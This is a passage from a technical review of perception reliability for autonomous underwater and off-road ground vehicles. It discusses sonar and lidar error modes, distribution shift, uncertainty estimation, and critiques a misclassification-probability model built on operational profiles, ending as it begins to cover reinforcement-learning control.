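Sound penetrates murky water, so AUVs also carry sonar. A side-scan sonar sends a pulse out to each side and records how strongly the seabed returns it. An echo that arrives after time $t$ came from a distance $r = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of sound. Each pulse adds one line to the picture as the AUV moves forward. An object that stands up from the seabed returns a bright echo and blocks the sound from the ground behind it, leaving an acoustic shadow. By similar triangles, an object of height $h$ at horizontal distance $x$ from an AUV at height $H$ casts a shadow of length

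$$L = \frac{hx}{H - h}.$$

An object half a metre tall and 20 metres to the side casts a sonar shadow 2.2 metres long when the AUV is five metres above the seabed, but 1.1 metres long when the AUV is ten metres up. A network trained on surveys from one height may not recognise the object in surveys from the other.

A forward-looking imaging sonar sends a fan of beams ahead of the vehicle and measures the distance and direction of each echo. It usually doesn't measure height, so an object's appearance depends strongly on how it lies. *The Marine Debris Forward-Looking Sonar Datasets* (2025) describes water-tank recordings that lacked some poses. The researchers also recorded objects on a turntable, which gave the learning algorithm many more shadow shapes.

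Echoes can also reach the sonar indirectly. Sound that bounces off the surface or a wall travels farther than the direct echo, and Xu and colleagues list this multipath interference among the main limits of acoustic sensing. If the detour adds four metres to the round trip, a second, false object appears two metres behind the real one. On the seabed, sand ripples produce rows of bright lines and shadows, while a pipe half buried in silt casts hardly any shadow. Rocks are uncommon in some sonar collections, and the seabed classifier in *BenthicDINO* (2026) was slightly biased towards ripples and fine sediment because it had far fewer examples of rock.

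### From laser points to drivable ground

Off road, perception usually has to produce a map of where the vehicle can go. In *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Bu, Sun and colleagues (2025) project each lidar point into the camera image, give it the colour of the pixel it lands on, and use the vehicle's estimated motion to line up successive scans. They flatten the result into a top-down grid of 300 by 300 cells, each 20 centimetres wide, and a network rates how passable each cell is.

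Such grids are full of gaps because lidar points thin out with distance and bushes hide what is behind them. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to fill the gaps, using measurements from later in the same drive as the correct answers. The network also predicts a safe speed and a penalty for crossing each cell. Training lowers the penalty where a human driver went and raises it where only the planner's lowest-penalty route went. Learning to fill gaps brought the planned routes closer to the human ones. In the field, a simpler network without this training gave a low penalty to vegetation outside the camera's view, and the vehicle drove towards it and got stuck.

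Many natural surfaces mislead the sensors:

- **Tall grass** returns laser pulses as a wall would, and it can also hide a rock.
- **Still water** reflects the beam away like a mirror and leaves a hole in the map, which a network may fill with flat ground.
- **Mud** can have the same shape as firm soil, and neither sensor measures whether the ground will bear the vehicle's weight.
- **Dust** produces echoes in empty air.
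- **Snow** covers the colours the network has learned and smooths over ruts.

A ditch is hard to detect because most of it is hidden from the vehicle's sensors. A lidar two metres above the ground and 20 metres from a ditch one metre wide can reach only the top ten centimetres of the far wall. At ten metres it can reach the top 20 centimetres. A UGV that travels at ten metres per second and brakes at five metres per second squared needs ten metres to stop, so its software has to recognise the ditch before the vehicle gets that close.

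### What each kind of error does to the vehicle

| Error | AUV | UGV | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle | Pipe under silt | Rock under leaves | Collision |
| False obstacle | Multipath echo | Tall grass | Detour, sudden stop, unfinished mission |
| Wrong class | Pipe taken for docking cage | Cone taken for vegetation | Vehicle follows the wrong rule |
| Wrong distance | Pipe nearer than estimated | Ditch edge nearer than estimated | Too little clearance |
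| Late answer | Current has moved the AUV | UGV has driven on | Correct plan for a past position |

Detecting an obstacle that isn't there is often the safe error, but not always. *OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions abrupt emergency stops among the effects of such false detections, and an AUV under ice has limited battery power for detours.

Off road, as under water, some perception errors are more dangerous than others. *SAM3 Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a competition with 64 classes of off-road surfaces and objects, many of which look almost the same. Mistaking one kind of low plant for another may be harmless. But in a field trial by Triest and colleagues, one system did not distinguish traffic cones clearly enough from the tall vegetation beside them, and had a collision.

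Distance errors can be small in good conditions, such as in a tank with firm walls and no current. *OASIS* (2025) reports that a sonar underestimated the size of a test tank by about 2 percent, or five centimetres in 2.2 metres.

How late a result arrives depends on the computer as well as the network. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, three existing networks processed 3.6 to 4.5 images per second on a modest graphics processor. A UGV travelling at 7.5 metres per second, the average speed of Bu and colleagues' vehicle when driving autonomously, would cover about two metres between results. Standard software optimisation raised the speed of OT-Drive, Zhao and colleagues' own network, from 3.7 to 21.1 images per second, which would cut that distance to 36 centimetres.

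### Why average accuracy hides the dangerous errors

*A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) gives results for OCRNet, an established network, on RELLIS-3D, a dataset recorded with a UGV. OCRNet labels 87 percent of pixels correctly. Its IoU is 93 percent for background and 83 percent for rough ground, but only 62 percent for obstacles, 60 percent for forbidden terrain and 28 percent for bumpy ground.

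The average is high because most pixels show harmless things that are easy to classify. Grass, trees and bushes dominate the labels in RELLIS-3D (*ConvBKI*, 2023). If a rock fills 1 percent of an image, a network that misses it can still be 99 percent accurate. Averaging the IoU over the six terrain groups gives each group equal weight and lowers OCRNet's score to 67 percent.

Even the IoU for obstacles alone does not distinguish missed obstacles from false alarms. A network scores 60 percent if it misses 40 percent of the obstacle pixels and raises no false alarms, or if it finds every obstacle pixel but also wrongly marks two-thirds as many other pixels as obstacles. The first kind of error may lead the vehicle to hit something, while the second makes it take detours. An error rate restricted to safety-related mistakes, which Dong and colleagues propose, should therefore count misses and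 false alarms separately.

### New places and new seasons

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in use follow a different probability distribution from the inputs in training. Familiar conditions may become more or less common, as when mostly clear water gives way to mostly murky water, or something new may appear. The correct answer for the same image may also change, because snow that bears a vehicle in January may hide slush in March. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) points out that researchers have mostly tested on data from the same distribution as the training data, and that nobody can anticipate and label every situation a robot may meet outdoors.

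In *Uncertainty-aware Perception Models for Off-road Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2022) argued that off-road datasets varied too little in season, location and time of day, and tested whether a network trained on one dataset would fail on others. They combined several datasets and tried the network on data from a UGV in a new environment. Training the network to represent its own uncertainty improved it by a significant margin. Off-road datasets still lack variety. The collection in *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) includes 6,000 labelled frames from RELLIS-3D, but they show only five scenes, and successive frames are less than a metre apart.

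Zhao and colleagues measured the effect by leaving some combinations of weather, time of day and road type out of the training data. A network might train on snow and on darkness but never on snow at night. The table gives the mean IoU, in percent, for drivable and undrivable ground in familiar and unfamiliar combinations from the ORFD and ORAD-3D datasets.

| Network | Input | ORFD, familiar | ORFD, unfamiliar | ORAD-3D, familiar | ORAD-3D, unfamiliar |
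|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | Camera and lidar | 92.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 85.8 |
| M2F2-Net | Camera and lidar | 91.3 | 69.0 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| ROD | Camera | 93.7 | 88.8 | 77.3 | 69.4 |
| OT-Drive | Camera and lidar | 95.4 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 89.9 |

OFF-Net lost 24 points on one dataset and fewer than three on the other. ROD, the camera-only network, held up far better than OFF-Net on ORFD but worse on ORAD-3D. The unfamiliar images come from two scenes in ORFD and four in ORAD-3D, so the result depends heavily on which scenes the team held back. Zhao and colleagues also found that networks using both sensors did well at night and badly on snow, while the camera-only network did the opposite. A single figure for performance under shift would therefore be misleading for any of these networks.

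A change of season can severely impair learned perception. Bu and colleagues trained a network on spring and summer driving and tested it on autumn and winter driving. In its basic form, the network marked 34.5 percent of the impassable ground as passable. It rejected passable ground only 1.4 percent of the time.

Changing location had a much smaller effect for Triest and colleagues, who trained a network on data from one site and tested it on unused parts of that site and on a second site. The average gap between the planned route and the human driver's was almost the same at both sites (1.39 against 1.40). The training data covered all four seasons, and the second site may have resembled the first. Yet the network had two collisions when the team used it to drive a full-size all-terrain vehicle round a snowy 1.4-kilometre course at the first site. The course included traffic cones, which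 were absent from the training data.

*BenthicDINO* tests networks on sonar images of shipwrecks that are absent from the training data. The best network reached an IoU of 0.445, which means that about 62 percent of a predicted outline lies on the wreck if the two have the same area. Without a comparable score on wrecks from the training sites, it is unclear how much of the error comes from the change of site and how much from the difficulty of sonar images.

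### Noisy data and missing data

Whether more training data will help an unsure network depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the image itself, as when silt hides the edge of a pipe, and more training images of the same kind will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, so better data can reduce it. The oat-milk experiment involved both, since training on turbid images recovered only some of the lost performance.

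One way to separate them is to train several networks and compare their answers. Let $p_m$ be the probability that network $m$ gives to "obstacle", $\bar{p}$ the average over $M$ networks, and $H$ the entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even chance. Then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the networks disagree. If every network answers 0.5, the total is 1 bit and $D$ is zero, which suggests noise. If half answer 0.99 and half 0.01, the total is still 1 bit, but $D$ is 0.92, which suggests missing data. Running many networks is slow, so Yang and colleagues compared two cheaper methods that switch off different parts of a single network: Monte Carlo Dropout, which chooses the parts at random, and Masksembles, which uses a fixed set of patterns.

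Agreement between the networks is weak evidence, however, because they all learned from the same data and can share its gaps. Networks also tend to be overconfident, as *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (2021) notes. Engineers can correct this by calibration, adjusting the confidence scores until about 90 percent of answers given with 90 percent confidence are right. But they calibrate on existing data, so the correction may not hold at a new site.

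Imperfect uncertainty estimates can still be useful. The network of Triest and colleagues predicts several possible costs for each cell, with a probability for each. The planner can use their mean or the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst cases. Suppose a cell has a 90 percent chance of cost 1 and a 10 percent chance of cost 10. Its mean is 1.9, but the average over the worst fifth of cases is 5.5. A planner that uses the mean rates this cell the same as one that certainly costs 1.9, while a planner that uses the conditional value at risk prefers the certain cell.

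On the snowy course, this change reduced collisions from two to none and operator interventions from two to one. Average speed fell from 4.8 to 4.5 metres per second. The counts are far too small to establish a rate, and the team calls its uncertainty estimate rudimentary. The rule for setting caution is also debatable. It raises caution when the vehicle is moving fast and lowers it when the vehicle is making little progress. This stops the vehicle from getting stuck in grass, but it also makes a vehicle that has halted in front of something strange gradually more likely to drive into it.

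### Better data, more sensors and learning from driving

The most direct remedy is more varied data, though the gains are often modest. *COARSE* (2025) combines roughly labelled local images with finely labelled images from elsewhere. With the same pair of small networks, the added images raised mean IoU from 72.1 to 74.1 percent on RELLIS-3D and from 70.3 to 73.3 percent on RUGD, another off-road dataset. Randomly altering the brightness and colour of training images added only 0.48 points in *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2025).

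Sonar data are scarcer still. *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025) lists a mine-detection set of 1,170 side-scan images and a forward-looking set of 3,752. Even so, *Mine-JEPA* (2026) trained a network on only 1,170 unlabelled sonar images, and it matched or outperformed DINOv3 at classifying mine-like objects. DINOv3 is a general network trained on a vast number of ordinary photographs. The test used small patches cut from sonar images, and classifying these is easier than searching a whole survey. Giving stronger general networks the same extra training without adapting the method made some of them worse.

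Synthetic images are cheap to produce and come with perfect labels, but they can get important details wrong. *Physics-informed simulation framework for realistic sonar image generation and statistical validation* (2026) closely reproduced the fine texture of real sonar images but not the complex shadows of ships. Ismiroglou and colleagues found that a common way of simulating turbidity reduces contrast but leaves edges sharp, so networks still performed well on many images that looked badly degraded. Networks that do well on such images may therefore still fail in real silt.

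A second sensor helps if it works where the first does not. In the tank tests of *OASIS*, sonar recovered the shape of the surroundings when the camera's view was blocked. The measurements from the two sensors still have to be matched to each other. *SonarSweep* (2025) trained a combined camera and sonar network in simulation, then retrained it on real tank data because the simulated signals differed too much from real ones. Combining sensors does not guarantee robustness, since OFF-Net and M2F2-Net both use lidar and still lost more than 20 points on ORFD.

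Zhao and colleagues attribute OT-Drive's better result mainly to a step that uses text descriptions of weather, time of day and road type to estimate what kind of scene the network is in. The network then uses that estimate to adjust how it interprets the ground. Adding this step to a basic version raised mean IoU in the unfamiliar ORFD scenes from 73 to 94 percent. The list of descriptions is fixed in advance, so a condition missing from it would get the nearest available description.

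Vehicles can also learn from their own driving, without human labels. Bu and colleagues treat ground that the vehicle has crossed as passable, and update the network's examples of passable ground during the drive. In the autumn and winter test, this lowered the share of impassable ground marked as passable from 34.5 to 19.4 percent. The share of passable ground marked as impassable rose from 1.4 to 5.1 percent. This is a good trade for safety, but the planner still received nearly a fifth of the impassable ground marked as safe. When the training data apparently included autumn and winter, 1.4 percent of impassable ground was marked as passable.

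The weakness of this approach is that a careful driver provides no examples of collisions. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) tested the effect of this in a simulated forest, with three runs on each of eight routes. The training data were about 27 minutes of driving in which the robot avoided trees and large obstacles. One network trained on these data reached the goal in only 9 of 24 runs. It treated trees and logs as passable and missed rocks covered with leaves. A system that judged the ground by its shape reached the goal in 15 runs, often after long detours around tall grass. The paper's new method, which combines the shape of the ground with a learned prediction of how bumpy the ride will be, succeeded in 23. Bu and colleagues address the lack of collision examples by using obstacles that a separate lidar program has confidently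 identified, such as trees, as examples of impassable ground. Their training data still lack examples of the hazards that the lidar program misses.

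## Estimating how often a classifier will be wrong in use

If a classifier seldom errs in clear water but often errs in silt, its overall error rate depends on how much silt it will meet. The reliability model of Dong and colleagues therefore combines estimates of how often each kind of input will occur and how often the classifier gets that kind wrong. The result is one number that engineers can compare with the requirement from a fault tree.

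### The operational profile and the misclassification probability

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the vehicle will meet in use. It contains more information than an operating domain. The domain of an inspection AUV might include any visibility from two to ten metres, while its profile also gives the share of approaches on which visibility is only two metres. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) likewise states that assessors of autonomous vehicles need probabilities as well as a list of possible scenarios.

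The misclassification probability is the chance that the classifier mislabels the next input drawn from this profile:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx.$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a camera image, and $Op(x)$ is its probability density under the profile. $I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the inputs the classifier mislabels.

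The estimated error rate depends on what counts as one input, since the detector may process 1,000 similar images during a single approach. Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise, so each object supplies one input. This brings $\lambda$ close to the error rate per approach required for the pipeline AUV's fault tree. The test images should therefore show objects as they first appear, small and distant, when detectors tend to do worst.

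An invented example shows how much the profile matters. Suppose that an AUV meets three kinds of water:

| Water | Probability of use | Error rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Hazy | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| Silty | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0200 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.0227 |

The classifier will be wrong on about one input in 44, and 88 percent of its errors will occur in silty water. Developers often test with equal numbers of images from each kind of water. That would give an error rate of 0.0703, the plain mean of the three rates, which is about three times the real rate. A test can also underestimate the error rate, which is dangerous. If the team collected its images mostly on good days, in the proportions 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the measured error rate would be 0.0038. That would satisfy the limit of 0.004 in the invented fault tree, although the real error rate is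 nearly six times as high.

### Four steps on a square

Dong and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem from a Siemens Mobility challenge. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The points belong to two classes, and a network has learned from labelled examples to tell them apart.

The analyst first divides the square into cells small enough that all points in a cell should have the same true label. In the labelled data, the two closest points from different classes were 0.004013 apart, so the team made the cells 0.004 wide. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

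Next comes the probability that an input will fall in each cell. The team estimated this with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump on every collected point and averages the humps:

$$\widehat{Op}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K_h(x - X_j).$$

The $X_j$ are the collected points and $K_h$ is a bell-shaped function of width $h$. Multiplying the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016, gives the cell's probability of use, $Op_i$. This step needs no labels, so an operator could use raw images from earlier missions.

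The third step is to estimate each cell's error rate, $\lambda_i$. The team draws random points inside the cell, runs the network on them, and calculates the share of answers that differ from the cell's true label. If the labelled data in the cell all belong to one class, that class is the true label. If the cell contains data from both classes, the team cautiously sets its error rate to 1. Most cells may contain no data, and for these the team treats the label the network gives most often as the true one.

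Finally, the analyst adds up the products:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i} Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

The sampling in the third step measures robustness, meaning how far the classifier's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. Robustness alone is poor evidence of reliability, because a classifier that answers "pipe" to every image never changes its answer, even when it is wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore count agreement with the true label, which they call astuteness. They also measure *how often* small changes cause an error, whereas many other methods check only whether any small change causes one. For example, a formal verification program called AI2 could not prove the network free of errors in any of four neighbourhoods around test images. The sampling method put the chance of an error below one in $10^{18}$ in three of them and at 42 percent in the fourth.

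### Results lower than the test error

The team tried the method on the Siemens problem and on two artificial sets of points, one sparse and one dense. The unweighted mean in the table treats all cells as equally likely.

| Data | Test error | Unweighted mean of cells | Estimate of $\lambda$ | Upper bound, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
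| Sparse set | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense set | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

In the Siemens problem, the estimate is higher than the unweighted mean because the network is wrong most often near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. But for all three estimates, the error on held-out test data is higher than even the upper bound.

The model assumes that the collected data represent use. If that holds, the test error is also an estimate of $\lambda$, and it should agree with the model's estimate except for chance. With 1,000 test points, however, an error rate of 0.0049 would produce about five errors, while the observed rate would produce 18. The low average over the cells may mean that the network is robust, as Dong and colleagues infer, but robustness doesn't explain why fresh points with known labels show more errors than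 the model predicts.

The vote in empty cells is a likely cause. Suppose every point in an empty cell is truly green and the network calls 95 percent of them red. The vote makes red the "true" label, so the analyst records an error rate of 5 percent instead of 95. With two classes, a true error rate of $e$ in an empty cell is recorded as the smaller of $e$ and $1 - e$, which never exceeds one half. Dong and colleagues assume that the network beats random guessing in every cell, but regions where it is consistently wrong are the most important ones for a safety assessment to find. They concede that the assumption is strong and suggest that people may have to label such regions.

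The results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. The gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse data and only 1.5-fold for the dense data, and the sparse data probably leave more of the error-prone cells empty. Another possible cause is that the labelled points include the network's training data. The network has already fitted these points, so the cells around them will look better than the rest. Until someone explains the gap, an engineer should enter the higher figure in the fault tree.

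The upper bounds are also very close to the estimates. Each bound is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. For the Siemens problem, the paper's table lists a "variance" of 0.000004, which would put the bound at about 0.0088, but the published bound is 0.004899. That figure follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, and the other two rows fit the same reading. The column therefore appears to be mislabeled, but the bounds are consistent with the method.

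A standard deviation below 0.1 percent of the estimate is still hard to believe. It comes from adding up the cells' variances,

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_i \left(E[\lambda_i]^2\,V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]^2\,V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\,V[Op_i]\right),$$

which is valid only if the errors in all the cells' estimates are independent. Suppose that 62,500 cells contribute equally and each contribution is uncertain by 10 percent. If the errors are independent they largely cancel, and the total is uncertain by $10/\sqrt{62{,}500} = 0.04$ percent. If they all go the same way, the total is uncertain by the full 10 percent. The errors here are certainly related, since the humps in the density estimate had a width of 0.2, or 50 cells. One unrepresentative cluster of data would raise the estimated use of thousands of cells together. Dong and colleagues say that they chose independence largely for mathematical convenience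 and that it is hard to justify in practice.

### From points to images

An AUV image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours consists of 196,608 numbers. Even dividing the range of each number in half would create so many cells that their count would have about 59,000 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore changed the method for images in two ways.

They estimate the profile in a compressed space produced by a variational auto-encoder, a pair of networks. One network reduces an image to a few numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from them. For the AUV, eight numbers were enough to preserve the main features of the objects and few enough to make kernel density estimation practical, but the background became blurred. This may be a drawback under water, because haze behind a pipe makes the pipe harder to recognise. If the eight numbers omit the haze, the profile cannot distinguish clear water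 from murky water.

They also examine a random sample of neighbourhoods in place of all the cells. Each neighbourhood consists of a rebuilt image and every image that differs from it by at most a fixed amount per pixel. With $k$ sampled neighbourhoods, the estimate is a weighted average,

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated density at neighbourhood $i$. The calculation of its uncertainty covers only the luck of the draw and ignores any error in the weights or in the local error rates.

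Errors inside a neighbourhood can be extremely rare, so plain random sampling would seldom find one. The team instead used adaptive multilevel splitting, which draws random images, keeps the 10% that come closest to fooling the classifier, draws new images near those, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability of error by one tenth, so estimating a chance of one in a million takes six rounds. For a set of small colour photographs, each neighbourhood still took an average of 6.74 seconds, so processing 25,000 neighbourhoods in sequence would take about 47 hours.

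Weighting the neighbourhoods' error rates by density seems to count the profile twice. The neighbourhoods are centred on collected images, and a random draw from those already picks the common kinds more often, so a plain average of the error rates would estimate $\lambda$. If the three kinds of water in the invented example were cells of equal size, the weights would in effect be 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, giving an estimate of 0.0054, less than a quarter of the correct 0.0227. Dong and colleagues calculate the plain average but treat it as the answer for a flat profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the model by most of the same team, describes a plain average over the test set as a simplification that works if the test set matches use. Since the model already assumes representative data, the plain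 average seems the better choice.

Double counting matters most when some kinds of image are much more common than others. This may help explain why the weighted estimate was far below the plain average for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The two were closer for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Test error | Estimate, 2021 | Estimate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
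| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.0365 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | – | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.085 | 0.234 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.163 | – | 0.097 |

The two versions of the method give estimates that differ by a factor of 77 on MNIST, for a network with the same reported training and test errors. The 2021 version examined the 170,000 most probable cells, while the 2022 version drew neighbourhoods at random. Because the analyst's choices can change the estimate this much, it can't yet serve as an absolute error rate. It may still be useful for comparing two networks.

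Adversarial training trains a network on images altered slightly, within a set limit, to mislead it as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the estimated misclassification probability by more than two-thirds but nearly doubled the error on ordinary test images. Whether the retrained network is safer than the original depends on how often a camera in use would produce disturbances like those in the neighbourhoods.

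### The simulated AUV and the physical Jackal

The AUV study used the simulated BlueROV2's images and YOLOv3 detector. Dong and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.06, or about 15 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The estimate was close to the plain average because no kind of image was much more common than the others. Adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification probability.

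It also made the detector worse on unaltered images. Mean average precision (mAP), on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on the test images, with drops from 0.97 to 0.91 for the pipe and from 0.91 to 0.71 for the docking cage. An AUV that has to dock may therefore perform worse with the network that has the better estimate.

Dong and colleagues fitted a real ground vehicle, a small wheeled robot called a Jackal, with a YOLOv3 detector for five traffic signs. As the sample of neighbourhoods grew, the estimates settled and their variance shrank. Adversarial training cut the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 on the training images, and to 0.80 on the test images. Average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.79 for the stop sign and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign, but hardly changed for the cross sign. The team concludes that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy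 can cancel the benefit of robustness. They summarise this by describing reliability as the product of generalisability and robustness, which is a way of thinking about the problem rather than a formula for calculating reliability.

The Jackal study shows that the method can run on images from a physical robot. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are correct, because the team reported them and the detector's precision but didn't count how often the moving robot misread a sign. The closest thing to a check used a decision tree that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients from 11 inputs. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples, which supports the sampling calculation but doesn't test whether the assumed distribution matches real patients.

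### How well the assumptions hold for these vehicles

The model needs data that represent actual use. The AUV's images came from a simulator, so the profile describes how often things happen in simulated missions. Dong and colleagues suggest building a better profile from the records of similar vehicles, reweighting the data with expert judgement, or updating the profile during operation and watching for sudden changes.

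A short record leaves the profile uncertain, and the calculation can include that uncertainty. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for teams of language models, and its method also applies to vehicles. Suppose an operator has logged 20 approaches: 14 in clear water, four in haze and two in silt. The method adds a few imaginary approaches, say two, and considers every way of dividing them among the conditions. If both are in silt, the probability of silt is 4/22, and if neither is, it is 2/22. With the error rates from the invented example, the misclassification probability ranges from 0.021 to 0.039. An operator who quoted only 0.0227 would be giving a figure near the favourable end of that range.

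The assumption of one true label per neighbourhood is weakest in murky water. Dong and colleagues base it on a 2020 study by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, which found that images from different classes in common datasets are well separated. But in murky water, a pipe six metres away may differ from the sand by only two or three brightness levels. An image of the pipe and an image of bare sand would then fall well inside the same neighbourhood of 15 levels. The method would give both the same label, although the vehicle should keep its distance only from the pipe.

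The small neighbourhoods also exclude most of the changes that matter at sea. Drifting silt, for example, can change pixels by far more than 15 levels. The resulting image belongs to a different neighbourhood, and the estimate includes it only if someone has collected a similar image. Dong and colleagues also assume that all variations within a neighbourhood are equally likely, but changes in light and water usually affect many pixels together.

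Successive inputs must also be independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) tested this assumption for classifiers in road vehicles. They calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify after a run without errors. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, this confidence rose at first but eventually fell towards zero as the run grew longer, because a long run without errors may only mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, 1,000 faultless approaches by an AUV along clean pipe are little evidence of how it will perform along silted pipe.

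Salako and Muhammad also found that an assessor needs to know what kind of error occurred. In one scenario, a classifier made a single error after a long faultless run. The further faultless run needed to restore confidence was about 1,000 times longer when the calculation distinguished missed dangers from false alarms, so an assessor who only counted errors would have accepted the classifier far too early.

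### What the estimate leaves out

The model covers only classification. Dong and colleagues note that a detector must also place the bounding box correctly, report the object in time and keep track of it, but they leave all three for future work. They also removed images that contained more than one kind of object, so the AUV estimate doesn't apply when a pipe and a docking cage are both in view, even though the vehicle may have to choose between them.

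The team had not yet tested the AUV in water. It planned a trial in a physical wave tank with adjustable waves and lighting, but no published trial of the reliability model under water appears to have followed. Other groups have since tested the same model of vehicle in tanks and pools, with different aims:

- Alinei-Poiană, Rețe and colleagues (2024), in *A BlueROV2-based platform for underwater mapping experiments*, used a pool with an overhead camera to check how well the vehicle located itself, detected litter and mapped it.
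- *DREAM* (2025) describes a survey of oyster shells and a pipe in a round tank 3.7 metres across. The researchers judged it by how much of the area the vehicle covered.
- *Onboard Vision and MPC Navigation for Underwater Robots* (2026) reports a test of a detector that recognises another BlueROV2. The researchers used 1,067 labelled images from recordings separate from those for training.

The 2026 test measured the detector's precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and its recall, the share of real objects that it finds. Both figures describe the test recordings, so to turn them into a misclassification probability, the researchers would need to know how often the conditions in those recordings occur at sea.

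### Estimates from labelled data

An alternative to the vote in empty cells is to pay for labels and use them efficiently. From a large collection of unlabelled inputs gathered in operation, *DeepSample* (2024) chooses a small number for people to label. It aims to find many errors while keeping the estimate of the overall error rate unbiased. Suppose a classifier is unsure about 500 of 10,000 images. People label 100 of these and find 20 errors, then label 100 of the other 9,500 and find one. The raw error rate among the labelled images is 21 in 200, or 0.105, but weighting each group by its share of the 10,000 images gives an estimate of $0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0195$. No label comes from the classifier under test, but the collection must still represent the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

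Engineers can also divide the inputs by conditions that people can name, such as fog or darkness, which are easier to count than cells in a space of pixels. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) proposes this kind of division and gives each combination of conditions a probability. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, add a way to update the error rates as labelled results arrive. If a detector has found $r$ objects and missed $s$ in a given situation, their estimate of its recall there is

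$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

The added numbers represent an initial assumption of even odds, which soon stops mattering as data accumulate. The overall figure is again a sum weighted by how often each situation occurs.

Herd and colleagues tested this on road images with a YOLO detector. Its recall for people was 0.653 over all conditions, based on nearly 25,000 people. In fog at dawn or dusk it found five people and missed 17, which gives an estimated recall of 0.25. With so few cases, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.44. The cell model would combine this weakness with the other results in one total, whereas an operator who sees the separate figures can keep the vehicle out of fog at dawn or collect more data there. The calculation also makes estimates less extreme when there is very little data. The detector missed the only truck in fog at night, and its estimated recall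 there was one third, not zero.

However, the situations are coarse. Herd and colleagues assume a constant error rate within each one, but misses may cluster among people in dark clothes at night, and missing a nearby person is worse than missing a distant one. Old results also count as much as new ones, so the estimate may lag if the detector's performance drifts. The number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added. For an AUV, five conditions such as turbidity, light and burial of the pipe, with four levels each, would make 1,024 situations. Collecting 22 labelled objects in each would require more than 22,000 in total, and the rarest combinations might not occur in years of operation.

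## Learned control and its transfer from simulator to vehicle

Some vehicles now use a learned component to steer as well as to recognise objects such as pipes. Misclassification probability is not a suitable measure for a learned controller, because the controller's commands affect the situations it meets next. One poor command can put the vehicle in a state where the next command is worse, so engineers have to judge the controller over whole runs.

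### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, known as a policy, by trial and error. At each time step the policy receives a description of the vehicle's state, chooses an action, and gets a number, the reward, for the result. An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when time runs out, the vehicle succeeds or it fails. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total

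$$J = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

Tunçay, Andres and Carlucho (2025), in *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles*, trained an AUV to move to a given position and orientation. The state consists of 12 numbers: the errors in position and orientation, and the speeds along and around each axis. The action is a force along each axis and a torque around it. The reward falls with the square of the errors and with large torques, fast rotation and sudden changes of command. Without the penalty for sudden changes, a policy may learn in simulation to switch between full thrust in opposite directions, which real motors do not tolerate.

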